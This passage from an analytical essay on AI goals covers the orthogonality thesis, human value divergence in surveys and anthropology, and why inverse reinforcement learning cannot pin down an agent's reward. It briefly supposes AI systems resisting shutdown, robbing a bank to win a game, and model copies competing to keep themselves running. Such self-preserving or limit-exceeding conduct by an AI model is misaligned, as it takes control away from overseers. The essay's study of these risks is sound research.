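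The reply works if understanding morality takes a separate faculty. It looks weaker if people discover moral truths with the same general reasoning they use in physics, because an agent that surpasses human beings at all reasoning would presumably find them too. Defenders of orthogonality would then have to reject premise 4 instead. They can point out that an agent may predict exactly what people will call wrong, as language models often do, without treating an act's being called wrong as a reason against doing it. A supporter of premise 4 can answer that such an agent knows only what people say about morality and has not made a moral judgment of its own.

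Häggström recounts that the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. He answered that an agent that switched for this reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular. It assumes that an intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what the Tall Order would call into question.

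### What counts as intelligence

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. On Monday he would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will be real and that he will hate it when Tuesday comes, so he has made no factual mistake. Parfit still thought the man's preference was irrational. If Parfit was right, full rationality restricts what an agent can want.

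Bostrom doesn't dispute this. He replies that the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning, which is what "intelligence" means in the thesis. The reply succeeds, but it narrows the thesis. An agent that was rational in Parfit's stricter sense might not be able to have just any goal. We can't settle by definition whether training that produces skilled planners also makes them rational in that sense.

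In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) question the same definition. They distinguish *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal, from *general intelligence*, the broader kind that humans have. People can ask whether a goal is worth pursuing and change it as a result. A superintelligent agent is supposed to exceed humans in virtually every respect, so it should be able to do this too.

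Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about such systems suppose it could work out that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. To reach these conclusions, it must reason about more than the game. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never go on to consider that some things matter more than winning at Go.

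Häggström replies that such a system could certainly have that thought, but would need some standard for judging it. As long as its goal is to win at Go, it will judge a change of goal by whether it would lead to more wins, and usually it would not. In one exception he imagines, a more powerful agent threatens to smash a paperclip maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, it gets 10¹⁷ paperclips, so giving up the goal of maximising paperclips results in the most paperclips.

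This reply is convincing for an agent with one clearly defined final goal. Human beings don't seem to be like that, and a trained network might not be either. It might have several loosely connected aims, and reflection could change them in ways that no single aim dictates. But if Ada starts by caring about bread and Ben about boats, both may revise their goals carefully and still end up with different ones. Müller and Cannon's question therefore weakens the claim that an intelligent agent will keep whatever goal it started with, but it doesn't show that intelligent agents will come to share the same goals.

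### Beliefs and values that change together

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), the AI theorist Jessica Taylor rejects both the view that intelligence and final goals are independent axes and the view that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence grows. She thinks agents do not divide neatly into beliefs that converge and values that stay fixed, because some parts of an agent change with intelligence without becoming the same in every agent. She very roughly guesses that the relationship is only 3 degrees from full convergence, while a commenter suggested 60 degrees, but she says it is unclear what question her number answers.

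One of her arguments is that more intelligent agents tend to have more consistent preferences. Parfit's man would pay on Monday to exchange Wednesday's headache for agony on Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning he would pay to change back. Anyone who noticed could take his money every week. An intelligent agent has a reason to get rid of preferences like these, so intelligence affects what agents want. But this doesn't favor human happiness over paperclips, because an agent can want either one consistently.

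Taylor also argues that the same behaviour can fit different combinations of beliefs and values. An agent that chooses by expected value picks the action *a* that maximises

Σ P(w) U(a, w),

where P(w) is the probability it gives to the world being in state *w* and U(a, w) is how much it values the result. If we double the weight of some states and halve the values of all results in those states, its choices stay the same.

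Suppose a robot gives rain a probability of 0.25 and has to decide whether to carry a rain cover. In rain, carrying the cover is worth 8 and going without it is worth 0. In dry weather, carrying it is worth 5 and going without it is worth 6. Carrying the cover scores 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 5 = 5.75, against 4.5 for going without it. A second robot gives rain a probability of 0.4 and values everything that happens in rain half as much. For this robot, carrying the cover scores 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.6, against 3.6 for going without it. Both scores are 0.8 times the first robot's, so the second robot will always make the same choice.

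Taylor concludes that if beliefs are not independent of intelligence, values probably aren't either. She considers this one of her weaker arguments, and it has less force when agents have the same world model. If the chance of rain is 0.25, a robot that assigns it a different chance is wrong. Two robots with the same accurate beliefs can differ only in what they value or in how they turn values into choices.

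Some goals also require a certain world model. An animal that cannot do mathematics can't value an elegant proof, as Taylor points out, and a robot that can only follow a white line can't want its customers to be happy. This is an exception to the orthogonality thesis, and the limits that Bostrom and Armstrong place on complex goals already allow for it. But it gives little support to the idea that goals converge, because an agent with a richer world model can represent more goals and so could have a wider range of them.

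When an agent's world model improves, a goal it already has may be stated in terms that the new model no longer uses. Peter de Blanc named this problem an *ontological crisis* in 2011. Suppose a robot's early model has two states for a parcel, "in the van" and "with the customer", and the robot values only the second. It later learns a more detailed model in which a parcel can be in the customer's hands, in a locker, with a neighbour or on a doorstep where someone is about to steal it. Its old goal doesn't determine which of these states count as "with the customer".

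One solution is to translate each new state *s* back into an old one, *f*(*s*), and value it accordingly:

U_new(s) = U_old( f(s) ).

But several translations may give the same answer in every case the robot has met so far, yet differ on whether the locker counts as "with the customer". Two robots that began with the same goal and learned the same new model could therefore end up with different goals.

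Taylor doubts that there is a satisfactory rule for choosing the translation, since advances in physics have distorted older pictures of the world as well as adding detail to them. A commenter replied that the lack of a solution so far is only weak evidence that there is none. Taylor's argument counts against equal ease and against a complete lack of correlation, because an agent's goals may have to change as it learns. But it doesn't show that goals change in the same direction in every agent, which would require a further cause, such as training that makes every robot favour the simplest translation.

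### Logic and causes

AI systems can come to share a goal even if the facts they agree on don't entail it. Children who grow up in the same town learn to call a dog a "dog" because the people around them do, though no fact about dogs entails that name. Similarly, two robots with the same picture of the world might both come to want to deliver parcels because they both earned points for it in training, even though that picture didn't force the goal on them.

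The is-ought gap rules out any logical proof that agents with the same world model must have the same values, so anyone who expects their values to agree has to name a cause. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests several. Most developers want systems whose goals are compatible with human life, and such systems may be no harder to build than systems with other goals. It might also be very hard to build a system that models social behaviour well without giving it some real sense of social responsibility. Another cause could be that cooperation benefits agents with many different goals.

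Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures an agent's goal as a point that may move as the agent becomes more intelligent. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point could come to rest almost anywhere. Under the Moral Realism Tall Order, there is only one resting place. There could also be a moderate number of resting places, with the starting goal determining which one the agent reaches. We can't determine by logic which picture fits trained networks, because that depends on what training does to them. If a thousand separately trained robots all wanted to deliver parcels, that would be evidence of a common cause and consistent with both of Hume's claims.

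## People who share a world and differ in values

Humans are the best-studied case of separate learners who end up with much the same picture of the world. Each person learns from a different childhood, yet adults almost everywhere agree that dropped cups fall, that fire spreads and that other people have thoughts they don't say aloud. People who agree on these facts still use them to pursue different goals. One person wants a large family, while another wants to be left alone with her paintings.

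People who agree on the facts of a case often disagree about what to do, so a model of the world as accurate as a human's doesn't determine an agent's values, though a much more accurate one might. This argument fails wherever the people who disagree turn out to have different beliefs about the facts.

People can disagree about which values count or about how much each one counts. Suppose a person *p* judges an outcome *x* by a weighted sum,

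V_p(x) = w₁ f₁(x) + w₂ f₂(x) + …,

where each *f* measures how well the outcome does by one value and each weight *w* is how much *p* cares about that value. Two sisters are discussing whether the younger one should take a job abroad. They agree that staying scores 9 for family and 3 for independence, and that leaving scores 4 and 7. The elder gives family a weight of 0.6 and independence 0.4, so for her staying wins by 6.6 to 5.2. The younger uses weights of 0.3 and 0.7, so for her leaving wins by 6.1 to 4.8. Both sisters recognise both values. An aunt who saw nothing good in independence would give it a weight of zero, and she would disagree with them about which values count.

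### Seven values in sixty societies

Anthropology provides some of the strongest evidence that people agree on which values count. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) collected 3,460 paragraphs about morality from ethnographies of 60 societies, chosen to represent six regions of the world. They looked for seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. Where a paragraph included a moral judgement of one of these behaviours, they recorded whether people considered it good or bad.

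Of 962 such judgements, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed dominance and fearlessness. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk treated respect for property as good.

Some of the seven values appeared in far more societies than others. Respect for property appeared in 54 of the 60 societies, helping family in 47, and dividing disputed resources in only 9. Much of this variation probably reflects the records and how they were coded. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive showed more of the values, and the coders did not count general praise of sharing as fairness in a dispute.

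However, the method made positive results likely, because merely mentioning "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. In a comment published with the article, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked what would refute the theory, given that some anarchist communities reject deference to superiors and some utilitarians deny that kinship has special moral weight. He also pointed out that people moralise about many things that have little to do with cooperation, such as sex and the treatment of the dead.

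Curry and colleagues attribute the agreement to problems of cooperation that every society has to solve. They could record only whether a value was present, because the ethnographies contained no measure of how strongly people held it. They had the impression that societies ranked the same values differently. Some put family before group, and others did the reverse. Some put revenge above almost everything, while others restrained it to keep the group together. If this impression is right, the 60 societies resemble the two sisters more than they resemble the aunt.

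### The same list with different weights

In a study published in 1992, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz asked students and teachers in 20 countries to rate how important each of 56 values was to them. The study included 40 samples of about 200 people each. Schwartz plotted the values so that those with similar patterns of ratings lay close together. In his theory, they form a rough circle, with compatible values such as tradition and conformity next to each other and conflicting values, such as self-direction, on the opposite side.

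Curry and colleagues summarise Schwartz's study in the supplement to their article. Schwartz considered conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for the welfare of everyone) "close to universals". But people in communal societies gave more importance to tradition, conformity and benevolence, while people in contractual societies gave more to self-direction, stimulation and universalism.

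Schwartz's plot resembles the neighbour comparisons that researchers use on neural networks. People in many countries largely agree on which values lie near each other, so one could say they share a map of values, but they differ in which of those values they prioritize.

*Cultural and personal values interact to predict divorce* (2025) reports that people who care more about self-direction, stimulation and hedonism find divorce easier to justify, while those who care more about tradition and conformity find it harder. The link between personal values and divorce was stronger in countries whose culture emphasises autonomy.

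Respondents to all such questionnaires may have different consequences in mind. Two people who disagree about divorce may simply expect different things to happen to the children. The Moral Machine, an online game about a driverless car whose brakes have failed, removes most of this problem. Players decide which of two groups of characters the car should kill, knowing for certain who the characters are and who will die under each choice.

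In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) gathered 39.61 million decisions about which characters to spare, from players in 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the characters' age, sex, number and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more often players spared characters with one attribute than with the other. The difference in probability for age was 0.49, which means players choosing between a young group and an old one spared the young about three times in four.

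The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Among the 492,921 players who filled in a questionnaire about themselves, no split by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion reversed any of the nine preferences.

The strength of the preferences varied more between countries. Awad and colleagues used the nine scores to group the 130 countries with at least 100 players into three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and much stronger in a "Southern" one, made up largely of Latin American countries and places with French influence. The Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women. So players could agree that youth and numbers both matter but disagree about whether to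 save one child or two pensioners.

The players volunteered, and they were probably younger and keener on technology than other people in their countries, which may have made the countries look more alike than they are. National averages are also a poor measure of agreement within a country, because an average preference near zero could mean that nobody cares about a factor or that half the players want one thing and half want the opposite.

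### Forty years of the World Values Survey

Since the early 1980s, television, schooling and the internet have given people in different countries far more information in common. If shared information made values more alike, national values should have converged. Jackson and Medvedev (2024) tested this in *Worldwide divergence of values*, using World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022.

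The researchers took the 40 questions asked in every round of the survey, scaled the answers from 0 to 1 and averaged them for each country. They used the standard deviation of these averages to measure the spread between countries on each question. The spread tended to rise over time for 27 of the 40 questions. The average trend was small, but between the first and last rounds the spread grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% for whether euthanasia is justifiable and 42% for the importance of obedience in children.

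Australia and Pakistan illustrate the change:

| | First survey | Last survey |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience is an important quality in children, Australia | 39% | 18% |
| Obedience is an important quality in children, Pakistan | 32% | 49% |
| Divorce is justifiable (0 to 1), Australia | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Divorce is justifiable (0 to 1), Pakistan | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Attitudes to obedience moved in opposite directions in the two countries. Attitudes to divorce moved the same way in both, but much further in Australia. Acceptance of homosexuality rose in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and about 2020, as income per head roughly doubled in each. It went from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30.

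A believer in eventual convergence could therefore argue that values are changing in the same direction everywhere, but faster in some countries than in others. Some of the data fit this. Divergence has slowed, and in the 33 countries surveyed in all three decades, values grew further apart between the 1990s and the 2000s but not between the 2000s and the 2010s. Yet acceptance of divorce, abortion and similar choices has stayed about level across Asia and Africa as a whole, and Pakistan moved in the opposite direction on obedience. Forty years may be too short a period to show whether such countries will change later or continue to hold different values.

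Neighbouring countries have become more alike in their values, relative to the rest of the world. After allowing for wealth, religion and other factors, the association between geographic closeness and similar values rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the last (these coefficients can be compared like correlations). Wealth was the strongest predictor throughout. These patterns suggest that values spread or develop through local causes, since the facts about divorce are the same on both sides of a border.

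Jackson and Medvedev's study and the study of 60 societies mostly cover different questions, so the disagreement in one need not contradict the agreement in the other. Of the seven questions on which countries diverged most, six concern sex, marriage or the ending of a life: homosexuality, prostitution, divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide. These are largely outside the seven cooperative behaviours. The remaining question, about obedience, overlaps with respect for superiors, but it measures how highly people prioritise obedience, and an Australian who leaves it off a list of important qualities need not think it bad.

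Whether people hold different values or only weight the same values differently also depends on how specifically one describes those values. Almost everyone recognises broad values such as "tradition" and "self-direction", so at that level a dispute over homosexuality is about how much weight each value should get. If "homosexual acts are wrong" counts as a value, some people hold it and others don't. A broad description of agents' goals can hide the difference that matters most, because two agents with the same abstract values may disagree about whether to permit a particular act.

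### Experts and twins

Unlike most people who answer surveys, philosophers have spent years thinking about the questions, and they have read many of the same arguments. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey completed by 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited. On what makes actions right, 32.1% accepted or leaned towards deontology, which centres on duties; 30.6% towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; and 37.0% towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character. The figures overlap because 15% gave a combined answer.

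People can disagree about theories and still agree about what to do, so the survey's practical questions are more relevant here. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Of the philosophers who answered, 63.4% would divert it and 13.3% would not. When the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, 22.0% would push him and 56.0% would not. Everyone who answers knows that the number of deaths is the same in both cases. On eating animals, 48.0% found meat acceptable in ordinary circumstances, while 44.9% favoured vegetarianism or veganism.

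Further argument doesn't seem to have brought philosophers closer to agreement. Among those who answered the survey in both 2009 and 2020, most positions gained or lost less than two percentage points. Bourget and Chalmers say this supports the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds, although changes in opposite directions would cancel out. The largest shift was 5.9 points towards not diverting the trolley in the trolley problem.

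This is good evidence that intelligent people can know the same arguments and still differ. It is weaker evidence that values are special in this respect, because philosophers also split on questions unrelated to values. For example, 38.4% leaned one way and 41.9% the other on whether abstract objects such as numbers exist. A majority, 62.1%, leaned towards moral realism, and so would say that at least some of their colleagues have made a mistake about ethics that better reasoning could correct.

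Twin studies address another possible explanation, that people differ in values only because they grew up in different places. Identical twins share almost all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people, and both kinds usually grow up in one home. If identical twins are more alike in their attitudes than fraternal twins, genes are a likely reason. In an invented example, scores on a conservatism scale correlate at 0.6 for identical twins and 0.4 for fraternal twins. The standard estimate doubles the difference and attributes 40% of the variation in scores to genes. It attributes another 20% to the shared home and the remaining 40% to everything else, including measurement error.

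*Genetic Influences on Political Ideologies* (Hatemi et al., 2014) combined nine studies with over 12,000 pairs of twins in five democracies and found a genetic influence on every measure of political ideology except a question that used the words "Left–Right". Earlier work had estimated that genetic differences account for 30% to 60% of the variation in social and political attitudes. These estimates assume that parents and friends don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their politics, which critics dispute. Small inherited differences in temperament may lead two children from the same home to weigh the same values differently, though no gene determines a specific opinion such as opposition to divorce.

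### My children first

People can share all their values and still want incompatible things. Leila and Marta each want the last place at the local school for their own child. They agree about how good the school is and how many places it has, and each puts her own child first to the same degree. They would give the same answers on a values questionnaire, but at most one of them can get what she wants.

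The two mothers are working for different outcomes because "my child" refers to a different child for each of them. In the weighted sum, "my child's welfare" has the same name and weight for both, but it is a different function of the world for each. If both had wanted every child in the town to have a good education, they would have been working for the same outcome. "The same goal" can therefore mean the same description or the same desired state of the world, and people whose self-regarding goals share a description can want different states of the world.

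Several of the values that Curry and colleagues found across societies favour a person's own family or group. Their coding guide includes siding with your family in a dispute and going to war to defend your group, and it describes respect for property as not stealing, "from your group at least". Two neighbouring peoples who both sincerely hold these values have a reason to fight each other, so people can all approve of loyalty and still pursue different outcomes.

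Even two copies of one AI model can have conflicting goals. Their weights are identical, so they represent every input alike and have the same world model. Suppose there is only enough server capacity to run one of them. If their final goal is that patients recover, either copy could shut down to make room for the other without setting back that goal. If each copy's final goal is to keep itself running, the shortage makes them rivals, even though no test of their representations or stated values could tell them apart.

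Whether copies of a model compete depends largely on what "itself" refers to. It could be the program running on one machine, the file of weights or all copies together. Copies that cared about the file of weights would have no reason to compete for the server. For goals of this kind, even perfect convergence between models would not determine whether they cooperate or compete.

### Where the comparison with people fails

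The analogy assumed that people share a model of the world, but they share it only in part. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries with similar religions have more similar values, even after allowing for wealth and geography. But religions also make claims about what exists, so someone who believes that God forbids suicide and someone who believes there is no God disagree about facts as well as values. Values also influence beliefs, since people tend to examine evidence more critically when it threatens something they care about. A person's horror at euthanasia may make them quicker to believe reports of its abuse.

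The World Values Survey doesn't separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values, so it can't show how much of the divergence would remain if people fully agreed on the facts. The Moral Machine and the trolley cases are better evidence because they give every respondent the same immediate consequences. Respondents still disagree, but their disagreements are narrower than those over divorce or abortion.

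Besides a picture of the world, people also share drives that evolution has given nearly all of them, such as hunger, pain, fear of death and attachment to their children. The agreement across 60 societies may owe as much to these drives as to what people have understood about cooperation. A neural network begins with none of these drives, and any goals it has must come from training. AI systems could in principle differ from one another, and from us, far more than people do, so the range of human values is a poor estimate of the range of possible goals.

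In practice, AI systems may differ less in their values than people do. Language models from competing companies learn from much of the same public text, and their makers use similar methods of post-training. People's upbringings vary more. A child in Pakistan and a child in Australia hear different languages, obey different adults and are praised for different things, which may explain much of the difference in values between the two countries. If human values vary mainly because upbringings do, models trained in nearly the same way could end up with similar values, even if facts don't logically determine goals.

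Identical twins raised together are the closest human equivalent of two training runs that differ only in their random seed. The twins start out more alike than the networks do, but their experiences differ more because they have different friends, illnesses and teachers. Identical twins still differ in their attitudes, and measurement error in the questionnaires explains only part of that difference. Different experiences could explain the rest, but if two such networks came to pursue different goals, the cause would have to be their starting weights or the order of their training data.

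## How many goals fit the same behaviour

To find out whether two trained networks have the same goal, an observer first has to work out each network's goal. The obvious evidence is their behaviour, but several goals can fit the same behaviour. If Ada drives to the bakery, she might want bread, like the street the bakery is on, or be keeping away from the harbour.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave inverse reinforcement learning its standard form, in which the observer assumes that the agent's policy is the best possible and looks for the reward function that makes it so. Here "reward function" means whatever the agent is maximising, rather than the score used to train it. They saw a key issue in *degeneracy*, which means that a large set of reward functions fits the same policy.

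### Zero fits everything

A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. If no route earns anything, all routes are equally good, so whatever the robot does is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that more observations therefore never rule this reward out.

Ng and Russell also found the exact condition that the other solutions have to meet. If the reward depends only on the state, we can write it as a list *R* with one number per state. The policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action *a*,

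(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_a is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action *a*, and P_π is the same table for the actions the policy chooses. I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state to an agent that keeps following the policy. So the condition means that a different action would not lead, on average, to a more valuable next state from any state.

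In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this gives 80 inequalities for 20 unknown rewards. Although the inequalities outnumber the unknowns, they still allow a whole region of solutions. If *R* satisfies them, so does 10*R*, and if two reward functions satisfy them, so does any mixture of the two. Ng and Russell picked a solution by rules of thumb, such as preferring rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin, but the observed behaviour fits the other solutions equally well.

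### Two rewards for one route

Reward functions that look very different can lead to the same choices. Suppose a robot at a depot can reach a customer either directly over cobbles that damage the parcel or by way of a bridge. From the bridge, it can also return to the depot. The job ends when the robot reaches the customer, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| Move | First reward | Second reward |
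|---|---|---|
| depot to customer | 6 | 4 |
| depot to bridge | 0 | 16 |
| bridge to customer | 10 | −10 |
| bridge to depot | 0 | −18.2 |

The robot takes the same route under both rewards, although the second seems to reward going to the bridge and penalise finishing the delivery from there. Under the first reward, the direct road is worth 6 and the bridge route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under the second, the direct road is worth 4 and the bridge route is worth 16 + 0.9 × (−10) = 7. In both cases, the bridge route is worth 3 more than the direct road, and once the robot is on the bridge, going on to the customer is worth 1.9 more than turning back.

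The second reward comes from the first by *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, analysed as a way to speed up training with extra rewards. Each state *s* gets an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* by action *a* becomes

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here the potentials are 2 for the depot, 20 for the bridge and 0 for the customer. The robot receives γΦ when it enters a state and loses Φ when it leaves, and these amounts cancel after discounting. Only −Φ for the starting state remains, so every route from the depot scores exactly 2 less and the ranking stays the same.

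This works on any map. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without knowing more about the environment, the only other change to the rewards guaranteed to keep the same behaviour optimal is multiplying them all by a positive number.

But the potentials were fitted to one discount factor. If both robots became less patient, with γ at 0.5, the first would value the direct road at 6 and the bridge route at 5, so it would switch to the direct road. The second would value them at 4 and 11, so it would keep using the bridge.

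### What different evidence leaves open

How much an observer can infer about an agent's goals depends on what the observer sees. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works this out for several kinds of data. It assumes that the observer has an unlimited amount of each and knows how the agent's choices depend on its rewards.

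| What the observer sees | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| every optimal action in every state | any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| a noisy agent, whose errors are rarer the more they cost | shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| noisy comparisons of complete routes | shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and rewards for moves that never come up |
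| noisy comparisons of route fragments of any length | only the rewards for impossible moves |

Errors can reveal how strongly an agent prefers one option to another. A perfect robot at the depot takes the bridge whether that route is better by 3 or by 0.1. A robot that picks each option with probability proportional to *e* raised to its value would take the cobbles about 5% of the time if the difference is 3 and nearly half the time if it is 0.1, so its error rate reveals the size of the difference. The same holds for people who compare two routes. If a person never errs, her choices reveal only the order of her preferences, which isn't enough to tell whether she would swap her second choice for a coin toss between her first and third. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the errors having exactly the assumed form.

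The ambiguity is harmless for many purposes. If engineers only want a policy that is optimal in the same environment, most of these kinds of data are enough, because every reward function that fits the data leads to an optimal policy.

A change of environment can remove that guarantee. Suppose a turn is equally likely to lead to a bridge or a tunnel. One reward function gives 5 for either outcome, and another gives 10 for the bridge and 0 for the tunnel. Both make the turn worth 5 on average, so nobody can tell from the robot's choices which one it has. If the council then closes the bridge and the turn always leads to the tunnel, the turn is worth 5 under the first reward function and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's effects differ in the new environment, then for any average value we choose, some reward function that fitted the old behaviour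 gives the action that value. The proof requires that rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself.

Later work has found similar limits in broader settings. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result about shaping from finite tables to general spaces of states and actions. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that a fixed pair of policies is not always enough to recover a player's exact reward.

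### When the coin moves

An agent stands in the middle of a corridor, and the game ends when it reaches either end. The agent values reaching a coin at *w* and reaching the right-hand end at 1 − *w*, where *w* is between 0 and 1. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end. Running right is worth *w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 and running left is worth 0, so the agent runs right and earns full reward whatever the value of *w*.

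Now someone moves the coin to the left end. Running left is worth *w* and running right is worth 1 − *w*, so the agent goes to the coin only if *w* is greater than one half.

| *w* | Running right in training | Running left, coin moved | Running right, coin moved | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | right |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | right |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | left |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | left |

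All these agents may have the same perfect world model. The one with *w* = 0.3 can detect the coin and work out how to reach it, but it runs the other way because that better serves its goal. Unlike a choice of units, this ambiguity matters, because the goals agree in every training situation but disagree after a distribution shift.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define the *training-compatible goal set*, the set of goals that training doesn't distinguish between. A reward function belongs to the set if, in every state the agent visited during training, the action the trained agent would choose has the highest expected reward. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin sits at the end of each level during training. When the coin was moved in a later experiment, agents ignored it and ran to the end.

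An agent's behaviour in training puts almost no constraint on the rewards in states it never visited. Krakovna and Kramar note that shuffling these rewards among the unvisited states gives a goal that still fits the behaviour, so ten such states with ten different rewards give 3,628,800 arrangements. If the agent could have reached those states during training, however, a large enough reward there would have made a detour worthwhile. Skalse and colleagues point out that the reward for leaving the familiar states may then have to be low enough to offset it.

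The size of the set doesn't show how likely each goal is. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal from the set uniformly at random, and list this among their simplifying assumptions.

### More environments

Moving the coin also helps the observer estimate *w*. An agent that goes left has a *w* of at least one half. If the coin is then placed five steps to the left, with the right-hand end one step away and γ at 0.9, the agent will go for the coin only if *w* is above about 0.60. Testing other distances narrows the range further.

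Amin and Singh turned this idea into a method. They imagine an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will and always sees the agent's optimal policy. She first gives the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, until she finds the best and worst states. Then, for every other state at once, she offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. For 1,024 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 27 rearranged environments are enough.

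The remaining ambiguity is in the units of reward. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, and Amin and Singh compare the difference to counting in dollars or cents. They also allow for a constant reward, since an agent that gets the same reward whatever it does may behave like any other agent.

Real experimenters have less control. In Amin and Singh's simulations, the experimenter could only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze where the best square was worth 10 and a few others were worth 1. With a single maze, even the best method tested misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

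Observing several agents known to share a reward can replace the repeated experiments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the agents' behaviour can determine the reward up to a constant if they act in suitably different environments or have different discount factors. (The two delivery robots above began to behave differently when they became less patient.) It also proves that no number of agents is enough when the environment includes certain things they can't affect. For instance, if a robot has no influence on the weather, its choices can't show whether it likes sunshine, which would matter only if it became able to change the weather.

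### A different goal or bad planning?

These methods assume that the observer knows how well the agent plans. If the coin is on the left and the agent runs right, it may be pursuing the right-hand end and planning well, or pursuing the coin and planning badly.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where the *planner* p, which includes the agent's biases and mistakes, turns the reward function R into a policy. A pair fits the agent's behaviour π if p(R) = π. Behaviour alone rules out no reward function, because any R can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always outputs π.

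A natural response is to choose the simplest pair, the one that the shortest computer program can produce. Armstrong and Mindermann show that at least three unhelpful pairs are about as simple as any pair can be:

- a planner that ignores its reward and always follows π, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that takes whatever pays best immediately, with a reward of 1 for each action π prescribes and 0 for any other;
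- a planner that takes whatever pays *worst* immediately, with the negative of that reward.

Some pairs of a goal and a way of pursuing it need only a description of the behaviour, π, and a few more lines of code. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce π, so none can be much simpler than these. The paper also argues that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complicated, because it must record human biases in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine.

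This last step is a conjecture and may be wrong. If a person's behaviour comes from certain goals and biases, the shortest description of the behaviour might be the one that lists them, which would make the three unhelpful pairs slightly longer. The argument also seems to prove too much. One could in the same way split the history of the universe into an empty beginning and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, yet few physicists would conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

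The objection doesn't apply to another of their results. For every pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward, there is an equally plausible-looking pair (−p, −R), in which the reward is reversed and the planner reverses it back. "Maximise R" and "minimise −R" take about the same amount of code, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether the agent loves coins or hates them. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help either, because both pairs produce the same behaviour in all of them.

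So the difference is harmless to someone who only wants to predict the agent, but it matters to someone who wants to give the agent what it wants, or to improve its planning while keeping its goal. If engineers took an agent's goal to be −R and gave that goal to an ordinary planner, the resulting system would avoid everything the original agent had pursued.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions* about what counts as a mistake or a plausible goal, and that observations can't supply these assumptions. People constantly make such assumptions about one another and often agree on them. Weaker assumptions can also help. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) reports that the set of possible rewards shrinks as an observer adds demonstrations from several imperfect agents. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement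 Learning* (2025) narrows the set by assuming that a time-varying reward rarely changes.

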